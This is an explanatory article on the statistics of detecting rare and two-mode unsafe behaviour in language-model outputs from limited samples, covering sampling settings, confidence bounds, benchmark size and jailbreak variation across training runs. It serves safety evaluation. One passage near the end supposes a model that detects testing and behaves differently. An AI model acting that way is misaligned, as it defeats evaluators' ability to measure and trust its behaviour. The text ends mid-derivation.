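# Detecting rare and two-mode behaviour in AI model outputs from limited samples

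## A model's behaviour as a distribution of outputs

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same prompt in many different ways. People who test a model for unwanted behaviour, such as giving out instructions for a weapon, see only a sample of those answers and have to judge from it what the model does in general. This is fairly easy when the model misbehaves half the time. It is hard when the misbehaviour is so rare that the sample may contain no cases of it, or when the model has two distinct ways of behaving and the sample happens to show mostly one. The statistics are largely standard, but language models have their own sources of variation, starting with how they generate text.

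### From probabilities to labels

A model writes in tokens, units that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then scores the whole vocabulary again given the longer text. An output is one complete response or, for an agent that uses tools, one complete sequence of actions, produced by repeating this loop until it ends.

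*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action.

| Next action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

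Suppose an evaluator is worried about the model denying the request. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the probability of a denial from about one in a thousand to nearly one in twelve, even though the model itself has not changed. Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability. With that total at 90% and the temperature at 1, the three most probable actions are enough, so the probability of a denial becomes zero. No sample drawn under that setting could reveal the failure, however large, but a customer whose software used a different setting could still encounter it. A failure rate therefore means little without the sampling settings used to measure it.

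Real models often have close calls of this sort. Berry (2026), in *LLMbench*, gave two models a question about an essay by Italo Calvino and looked up the probability of each token they produced. At the 26th position, the token in Gemini 2.0 Flash's output had a probability of only 11.76%, and the token in GPT-4o's output had a probability of 49.27%. Each such draw changes the context for every later token, and the number of possible outputs grows quickly. Hydari and Iqbal count about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. An evaluator therefore can't list all of a model's outputs with their probabilities and can only sample some of them.

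Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, makes a model give nearly always the same output to a given prompt. Most software uses it when the user sets the temperature to zero. The output can still vary with the server's workload. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers up. Because of rounding, the sum depends slightly on that order. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt with greedy decoding on Qwen3-8B. In a batch of eight identical copies, the output departed from the run-alone version at the 58th token, while the outputs from three larger batches matched the run-alone version exactly. This shows that the effect can occur, but a single prompt is not enough to estimate how common it is.

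The bigger problem with greedy decoding, though, is that it can miss rare behaviour entirely. In the toy case, the model looks up the order every time under greedy decoding, so a greedy test would never show a denial. A customer whose software samples at temperature 1 would get one about once in fifty tries.

To turn outputs into data, a grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each one shows the behaviour in question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the grader as a function $B(o)$ that equals 1 if output $o$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. In the paper's tests of whether models would give instructions for making dangerous substances, one measure counted only a single exact sentence. It missed the same instructions in a different word order, so another measure searched the whole output for a telltale keyword.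 Other graders give a score, such as a rating from 1 to 5, instead of a yes or no.

Graders disagree about how to label outputs, and collecting more data does not fix this. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two models sorted outputs to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and full answers. They gave the same label 89.1% of the time, but most outputs were plain refusals, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.62. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) explains that averaging over more prompts and outputs reduces sampling error, but the effect of the scoring method remains unless the evaluator tries several methods.

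### Which prompt, which draw, which training run

Even with the settings and the grader fixed, a label can differ between tests because the evaluator used a different prompt, the software sampled a different output for the same prompt, or the model came from a different training run.

Take a single prompt on a single model. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a sampled output shows the behaviour the prompt's *elicitation probability*. In symbols, for a prompt $x$, it is $p(x) = P(B(o) = 1)$, where $o$ is an output drawn for $x$. To estimate it, one samples the same prompt many times and takes the fraction of outputs that the grader flags. Larsen's data show how far from 0 or 1 it can lie. He put 876 harmful requests to each of four smallish models, twenty times per request, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the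 requests received more than one kind of label. One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. (Some of this is the grader again. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between seeds, and for one model at least 9 of the 81 requests that did so owed it to the grader alone.)

The *failure rate* is the average of the elicitation probabilities over a stated set of prompts. Suppose users send three prompts equally often, with elicitation probabilities of 0%, 2% and 10%. The failure rate is 4%. If they instead send the third prompt 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the failure rate rises to 8.2%, even though the model hasn't changed. "The model's failure rate" therefore always means its failure rate on a particular set of prompts, sent in particular proportions.

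Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the part of the variation due to prompts from the part due to draws with a standard identity, the law of total variance. For a yes/no label it reads:

$$\underbrace{r(1-r)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)]}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]}_{\text{between draws}}$$

where $r$ is the failure rate. The left-hand side depends on $r$ alone. So a model that fails on half of its outputs has a total variance of 0.25 whether it tosses a coin on every prompt or fails reliably on half the prompts and never on the others. Settings shift the balance too. Comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that differences between draws dominated at temperature 0.8 and differences between questions at 0.2, while the total hardly moved. All of his data come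 from tests of correct answers, so the balance for refusals or for rare misconduct may be quite different.

The share of variance that comes from repeated sampling also depends on what is measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and a hundred outputs for each combination. Repeated draws from one model on one prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 34% of the variance in their number. The prompt version accounted for 36% and 4%, respectively. All ten versions asked for the same thing, so they differed less than ten separate requests would. Romanou and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the effect of wording from that of the request itself by splitting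 variance into item difficulty, wording and run-to-run variation.

The training run is the source of variation that evaluators most easily overlook, because they usually test only one model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models to study this variation. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, changing only the random seed, then made two safety-trained versions of each, changing only the order of the safety-training examples. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreaks (prompts that dress up a harmful request to get past a model's refusals) twenty times each. For every pair of models, they correlated the rates at which each prompt got past refusal, correcting for the noise from sampling only twenty outputs per prompt. The correlation was 0.984 for models that shared a pretraining run and 0.811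 for models with the same data but separate pretraining runs. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data.

Overall rates also vary between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model repeatedly on the same data with the same settings. In their most extreme case, the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a spread between otherwise identical training runs of roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark, which was ±3.4 percentage points.

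None of this matters much to someone who is testing the exact model that a company will release, since for that person the training run is fixed. It matters a good deal once the company trains a replacement. No number of further outputs from the old model would reveal which prompts break the new one. (Chang and colleagues worked with models of at most a billion parameters, so whether the effect is as strong in the largest systems is an open question.)

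### What the sample is for

The number of outputs an evaluator needs depends on the question. If the question is only whether a behaviour can happen at all, one confirmed case is enough. The evaluator can use a short formula to calculate from the failure rate how many outputs are likely to include such a case.

Estimating the failure rate takes more outputs than detecting that failures occur. If the true rate is 0.1%, then 10,000 independent outputs contain ten failures on average, but counts of five and fifteen are both plausible, and they give estimates of 0.05% and 0.15%, which differ by a factor of three.

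Recognising that outputs form two groups is a different task because it concerns the shape of the distribution. Behaviour is bimodal, or two-mode, when it falls into two separate clusters with little in between. To detect this, an evaluator needs enough cases from the smaller cluster to distinguish it from a few outliers, and enough cases overall to be confident that the gap between the clusters is not an accident of sampling. Yes/no labels from a single prompt cannot show whether behaviour is bimodal, because they have only two possible values however the model behaves. The evaluator needs a graded measure, such as a score for each output or an elicitation probability for each prompt.

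Rare behaviour matters mainly because models answer far more prompts in use than in testing. According to Jones and colleagues, a typical evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models receive billions a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in an evaluation but works after about a million attempts in the real world. A failure that occurs in one output in a million would almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 outputs, but would appear about a thousand times in a billion.

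### Two models with one failure rate

Suppose two models, A and B, each fail on 0.1% of their outputs overall. Model A has an elicitation probability of 0.1% on every prompt. Model B always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never fails on the rest. A billion outputs from either model, spread over all the prompts, would contain about a million failures.

Users would notice the difference between models A and B. Someone who gets a bad output from model A can ask again and will almost certainly get a good one, whereas someone who uses one of model B's bad prompts will get a failure every time. Developers would notice too, because only model B has particular prompts that they could find and fix. Real models are messier than either. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with elicitation probabilities that were below 1% but not zero. This is a little like model A, except that the probabilities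 varied a great deal between prompts, and the few prompts with the highest probabilities often accounted for much of the risk.

Suppose an evaluator can sample 1,000 outputs from one of the two models but doesn't know which model it is. She could ask 1,000 different prompts once each, one prompt 1,000 times, or 100 prompts ten times each. Does her choice affect her chance of catching at least one failure? If she catches one, could she tell whether it came from A or B?

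## How many outputs it takes to see a rare behaviour once

The simplest option for the evaluator is to run 1,000 different prompts once each. If she draws them at random from what users will send, each output has a 0.1% chance of being a failure, whether she has model A or model B. A sample of 1,000 outputs contains one failure on average, but her chance of catching at least one is only about 63%.

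### The chance of at least one failure

Let $p$ be the failure rate and $n$ the number of outputs. Assume that the outputs are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others. Each output avoids failure with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ of them avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

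If each output independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the probability of seeing no failures in 1,000 outputs is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.368. The evaluator therefore has a probability of about 0.632 of seeing at least one. Samples of this size contain one failure on average because those with two or more offset those with none.

To choose the sample size in advance, set this expression equal to the desired chance of detection, $c$, and solve for $n$:

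$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-c)}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For a 95% chance of detection, the evaluator needs about $3/p$ outputs, since $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996.

| Failure rate | Outputs for a 50% chance | for 95% | for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
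| 1 in a million | 693,147 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

When a behaviour is ten times rarer, it takes about ten times as many outputs to see it once. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a safety-trained model that might produce an unsafe output once in a million times, and gives ten outputs per prompt as a reasonable budget. At that rate, ten outputs have about a one in 100,000 chance of including an unsafe one. The paper therefore tries to predict, for each prompt, how many outputs it would take to reach the first unsafe one. That number varies widely even when the rate is fixed. At one in a million, there is a 5% chance that the first unsafe output comes within about 51,000 outputs and a 5% chance that it takes more than 3 million.

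### What a clean sample rules out

More often, an evaluator already has a clean sample, meaning one with no failures, and wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. Suppose all 1,000 of her outputs are fine. A true rate of 1% is hardly credible, since it would produce a clean sample only about once in 23,000 tries. A true rate of 0.1% remains entirely credible, because it would produce one 37% of the time. The usual place to draw the line is the rate at which a clean sample would have a probability of just 5%:

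$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a thousand outputs with no failures give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. A model that failed at that rate would fail about three million times in a billion outputs.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was growing quickly and some surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30. At exactly 30, the approximation gives 10%, close to the exact formula's 9.5%.

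The bound is an upper limit on the true rate, not a best guess at it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, explains that regulators want companies to use $3/n$ to classify the frequency of a side effect that was not seen in trials and was discovered only after the drug went on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, a hundred clean outputs give a bound of 3% because the sample is small, and they are no evidence that the model fails 3% of the time. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty samples of that size would come out clean. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound.

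The *Clopper-Pearson interval* extends this reasoning to samples that do contain failures. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the outputs that a model gives to a single prompt. For $x$ failures in $n$ outputs, the two ends of a 95% interval solve

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_{\text{lower}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_{\text{upper}}) = 0.025$$

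where $X$ is the number of failures in a fresh sample of the same size. The upper end is thus a rate so high that a sample with $x$ failures or fewer would be a surprise, and the lower end is a rate so low that $x$ or more would be. One failure in 1,000 outputs gives an interval from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, which spans a factor of more than 200. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is $1-0.025^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$. The figure is higher than $3/n$ because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the top, where the one-sided bound allows 5%.

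One of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments shows how much room a clean sample can leave. They asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an output as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. At temperature 1, their budget of 1,000 tokens paid for about 70 short outputs. None was harmful, and the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0 to 5.2%. The researchers then spent the same budget on a search through the model's possible continuations, which turned up particular harmful outputs with a combined probability of about 4 in ten million. The true rate under those settings can't be lower than that, so the behaviour was certainly possible. It could still have been anywhere within a range of five orders of magnitude. (A keyword grader is crude, and "harmful" here means little more than that the output named a chemical.)

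### Why the usual error bar fails

Many evaluations report an error bar from introductory statistics, which relies on the normal approximation. It takes the observed rate $\hat p$ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With no failures, $\hat p$ is zero, so the square root is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether the evaluator sampled ten outputs or ten million. The formula uses the observed rate to estimate how much samples vary, so an observed rate of zero gives an estimate of no variation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out this problem and advises against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

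However, they drew the true rates evenly from between 0 and 1, so few were very low. For rare failures, the formula remains unreliable well past a few hundred outputs. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all samples. Their interval ends at about $2.96/n$, which is just above 0.5% for 591 observations and just below it for 592. If the true rate is 0.1% and the evaluator draws 1,000 outputs, 37% of samples contain no failures, and all of their intervals exclude the true rate.

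### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian calculation gives a direct probability that the rate $p$ lies below some figure, but the evaluator must supply a prior, a distribution describing what she believed about the rate before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta($a$, $b$), with density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $x$ failures in $n$ outputs, the distribution becomes Beta($a+x$, $b+n-x$), so the prior has the same effect as having seen $a$ failures and $b$ good outputs before the test.

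Two priors are often considered neutral. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After a clean sample of $n$ outputs, its 95% upper bound is about $3/(n+1)$, close to the $3/n$ given by the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. A clean sample removes the weight near 1 but leaves the weight near 0, so the upper bound is lower, at about $1.92/n$.

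| Method | Upper limit after 1,000 clean outputs |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.19% |
| Uniform prior | 0.30% |
| Rule of three | 0.30% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 0.37% |

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue from this gap that neither prior is neutral when the count is zero. Both priors also put half their weight on rates above 50%, which hardly anyone would consider plausible for a rare event. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on what is already known. In their example, an old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's rate. A prior centred on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%, gives an upper bound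 of 0.11%.

An AI evaluator could use the previous model's failure rate as a prior in the same way. But most of the reassurance would then come from the prior rather than the test, and it would be justified only to the extent that the two models are similar. Chang and colleagues found that separately pretrained models break on different jailbreaks, which is a reason for caution.

A high bound isn't always the cautious choice, either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate puts her chance of having the disorder below 2%. Winkler and colleagues used the average of their distribution for the false-positive rate instead and got 5.3%. Similarly, an evaluator who used the upper bound as her grader's false-positive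 rate would be too quick to dismiss the first failure it flagged.

For samples that contain some failures, Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys interval or the closely related Wilson interval when there are 40 observations or fewer, and a simplified version of Wilson when there are more. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson or a Bayesian interval, arguing that Clopper-Pearson is wider than it needs to be. The extra width seems tolerable for a safety claim. The sensible methods in the table differ by a factor of about two, and the evaluator could gain as much by doubling her sample.

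### Measuring a rate and comparing two

How many more outputs it takes to estimate a rate than to detect one failure depends on the precision required. When failures are rare, the standard error of the estimated rate is about $\sqrt{p/n}$. To bring it down to a chosen size $\varepsilon$, an evaluator needs

$$n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If a behaviour occurs in one in 100,000 outputs ($10^{-5}$), it takes about 300,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating its rate with a standard error of one in a million ($10^{-6}$), a tenth of the rate, takes $10^{-5}/10^{-12}$, or ten million outputs, which is over thirty times as many.

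At a failure rate of one in 100,000, ten million outputs contain about 100 failures. The relative precision of the estimated rate depends on the number of failures. A standard error of a tenth of the rate requires about 100 failures, however low the rate is, and a standard error of half the rate requires about four. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, recommend setting the margin of error relative to the rate. A margin of 0.1 percentage points is tight for a failure rate of 20% but useless for a rate of 0.01%. In McGrath and Burke's tests, the Clopper-Pearson, Wilson and two other common intervals performed similarly when judged by both relative margin and coverage.

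Comparing two models is also expensive. Say a developer claims that a new version has halved the failure rate, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The standard formula for the number of outputs needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With $z_\alpha = 1.645$, the test has a 5% chance of showing an improvement when there is none, and with $z_\beta = 0.842$ it has an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The evaluator needs about 37,000 outputs from each model, or about 47,000 to also detect a change for the worse. With 37,000 from each, she would be comparing about 37 failures with 18 or 19. With 2,000 from each, she would be comparing about two failures with one, and chance could easily reverse the order.

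### From "no failures" to "safe"

If none of $n$ sampled outputs contains a failure, the test can show only that the failure rate is probably below about $3/n$. People often conclude from such a result that the model is safe, but whether a rate that low is safe depends on the harm and on how many people use the model. A rate of 0.3% might be acceptable for rude replies but would be alarming for working instructions to make a weapon. The bound itself also depends on several assumptions.

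The outputs have to be independent. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* notes that a model's outputs are not always independent. For example, an evaluator using greedy decoding on one prompt would learn little more from 1,000 outputs than from the first.

The test prompts have to represent those that users will send. A model might fail on every request in Welsh, and a million clean outputs in English would not reveal it. A clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on the failure rate over another set unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real prompts from users of a public chatbot site. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another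 but less than 0.06 against the real ones. However, the real prompts came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble those of actual attackers.

The bound on the true rate assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound after 1,000 outputs with no recorded failures doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before believing that there were none.

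Finally, the model has to behave the same way in the test as it does in use. If it detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, a larger sample gives a more precise measure of its behaviour under test, but not of its behaviour in use.

### Which claims a benchmark can support

In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur works out what published safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts) can establish when a model passes them without a failure. Kaur, the only author, works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges. The closed-form results below agree with a fresh calculation, and a textbook formula reproduces the simulated results to within two percentage points.

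The paper uses the term *false certification* for the case in which a model with an unacceptable failure rate produces a clean sheet. Its probability is $(1-p)^n$, the other side of the detection formula. The audit covered eight test suites, including these five:

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean sheet if the rate is 1% | if it is 0.1% | Upper bound after a clean sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
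| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | below 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

At a failure rate of 1%, seven of the eight suites keep the chance of false certification below 5%. At 0.1% none does, because that would take 2,995 prompts and the largest suite has 2,100. The suites are worse at comparing models. If a new model halves a 1% failure rate, the suites have between a 14.9% and a 59.3% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

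Kaur audited only the sample sizes, taking the number of prompts from each suite and assuming the failure rates. Two of the suites don't measure harmful outputs. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur included them because developers cite them in support of the same kind of claim.

The more original part of the paper concerns how far a result should change one's mind. Suppose a model's failure rate is either $p_u$, which would be unacceptable, or half that, $p_s$, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is its probability under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

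$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. If exactly one output fails, the ratio is $2\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$, with a factor of 2 because a failure is twice as likely under the higher rate. If someone initially considers the two rates equally likely, a test of 520 prompts would change the probability of the higher rate as follows.

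| Candidate rates | After a clean sheet | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 43.5% | 60.7% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49.4% | 66.1% |

In the bottom row, a clean sheet barely changes anything, because a clean sheet was almost certain under either rate. One failure nearly doubles the odds. In the top row, a clean sheet is strong evidence for the lower rate, since the higher one would have produced about five failures. Kaur calculates that a clean sheet and a single failure carry equal weight when the higher rate is about

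$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{n}$$

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. Below that rate, one observed failure outweighs a clean sheet. Above it, the clean sheet counts for more.

Kaur emphasises this reversal, noting that at a rate of 1%, seeing no failures carries 1.4 times the evidence of seeing one. That is correct but less striking than it sounds, because both results favour the lower rate. As the top row of the table shows, above a rate of about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced more than one. Seeing no failures outweighs a failure that counts against the model only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

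All of this concerns how often the model fails. A sample with no failures is almost no evidence about whether the model can produce a certain output at all, while one confirmed case shows that it can. Kaur warns against comparing evidence about how often a model fails with evidence about whether it can fail, because this would make a failure look about eighteen times as weighty as a sample with no failures.

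The required test size depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who considers releasing a dangerous model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, should require a test large enough that seeing no failures would shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the rate of concern is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur assumes that no benchmark can exceed 100,000 independent trials. With that limit, a test with no failures can't shift the odds even by a factor of two when the rate of concern is below about 1 in 72,000, so Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging benchmarks for such harms and rely on other evidence. The limit of 100,000 is a judgement about cost, though, and a company that could generate and grade ten million independent outputs would lower the 1 in 72,000 threshold to about 1 in 7 million.

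### Are safety benchmarks worthless?

Kaur wrote the paper partly in reply to critics of safety testing, who have asked whether results from different systems are comparable, whether a model that refuses one wording of a request will refuse another, and whether the samples are large enough. Kaur accepts these criticisms but disagrees with those who conclude from them that benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur compares safety testing to drug trials. Early drug approvals relied on the absence of side effects in small trials as proof of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Regulators responded by requiring trials large enough to support the claims made for them, and nobody concluded that trials were useless. Similarly, a developer whose model passes AdvBench cleanly can say that a harm rate as high as 1% is now much less likely. For a harm that might occur once in 10,000 outputs,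 the developer can report only the upper bound of 0.57%.

This answers the complaint about sample size well, but it answers the other complaints less well. The 0.57% bound applies to prompts like AdvBench's, and Kaur's own comparison with real prompts is a reason to doubt that it applies to much else.

Red-teaming can be an alternative to larger samples. People or programs try to make a model misbehave, adapting their attacks as they go. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unacceptable models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unacceptable by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, one failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Interpreting a failed campaign therefore requires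 the success rate against acceptable models as well as the rate against unacceptable ones, which is the figure red-teamers usually report. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each attempt builds on the last.

Ordinary tests raise the same question of what to count. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five outputs for each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful outputs. It reports that about half of the outputs were harmful on one of the four prompts, so the total was between five and eighteen, or 0.3% to 1.1% of all outputs.

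## Many prompts or many answers to each prompt

Either model will give the evaluator one failure on average, however she divides her 1,000 outputs among prompts, but with Model B the division changes her chance of seeing at least one. Suppose she uses 100 prompts and draws ten outputs for each. With Model A she still has 1,000 independent tries at 0.1%, but with Model B she has only 100, because the ten outputs for a prompt either all fail or all pass. The chance that all 100 prompts are good, and she sees no failures, is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90.5%.

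| Design | Chance of at least one failure: model A | model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 output each | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 100 prompts, 10 outputs each | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10 prompts, 100 outputs each | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 prompt, 1,000 outputs | 63.2% | 0.1% |

In the second design she will usually see no failures from model B, but if she picks a bad prompt, all ten outputs for that prompt will fail, so her average number of failures is still one.

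The number of prompts also affects what a clean sample rules out. A thousand clean outputs from 1,000 prompts put a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If they came from 100 prompts and she can't rule out a model like B, she has to apply the rule of three to the number of prompts rather than the number of outputs, and the bound rises to about 3%. With ten prompts, it is 26%.

Using more prompts never reduces the chance of catching a first failure. If $p$ is the elicitation probability of a randomly drawn prompt and $r$ is the failure rate, the chance that $m$ outputs for that prompt are all fine is

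$$\mathrm{E}[(1-p)^m] \ge (1-r)^m$$

by Jensen's inequality, and for $m$ above 1 the two sides are equal only if every prompt has the same elicitation probability. The right-hand side is the chance that $m$ outputs for $m$ different prompts are all fine. So one output per prompt is the best design for detection, as long as she can keep drawing new prompts from the population she cares about.

### Telling model A from model B

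That design can't distinguish the two models, because with one output per prompt, the number of failures follows the same distribution for both. Even a sample with five failures would be no evidence of which model produced it.

The remedy is to rerun any prompt that fails. Model B will certainly fail on it again, while model A will do so once in a thousand times. If she started from even odds, a second failure makes model B a thousand times more likely than model A, and a good output rules model B out. In this idealised case, one extra output is enough. Real models have elicitation probabilities in between, and twenty repeats would easily separate a prompt that fails half the time from one that fails once in a hundred. (She should also read the output that failed. If the grader flagged it by mistake, a clean rerun would look just like model A.)

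This two-stage plan takes little extra work because so few prompts need a second look. It also shows whether there is a particular prompt to fix, which a developer would want to know next.

### What a repeated output is worth

Survey statisticians dealt with this problem long before language models existed. Interviewing ten people in one household tells a pollster less than interviewing one person in each of ten households, because members of a household tend to agree. The usual measure of agreement is the *intraclass correlation*, written $\rho$. For model outputs, it is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

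$$\rho = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}}$$

Model A has $\rho = 0$ and model B has $\rho = 1$. With yes/no labels, if one output for a prompt fails, the chance that another output for the same prompt also fails is $r + \rho(1-r)$, which is close to $\rho$ when failures are rare. Rerunning the prompts that failed therefore gives a rough estimate of $\rho$.

Now take $k$ prompts with $m$ outputs each. The variance of the estimated failure rate is

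$$\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{km} = \frac{r(1-r)}{km}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

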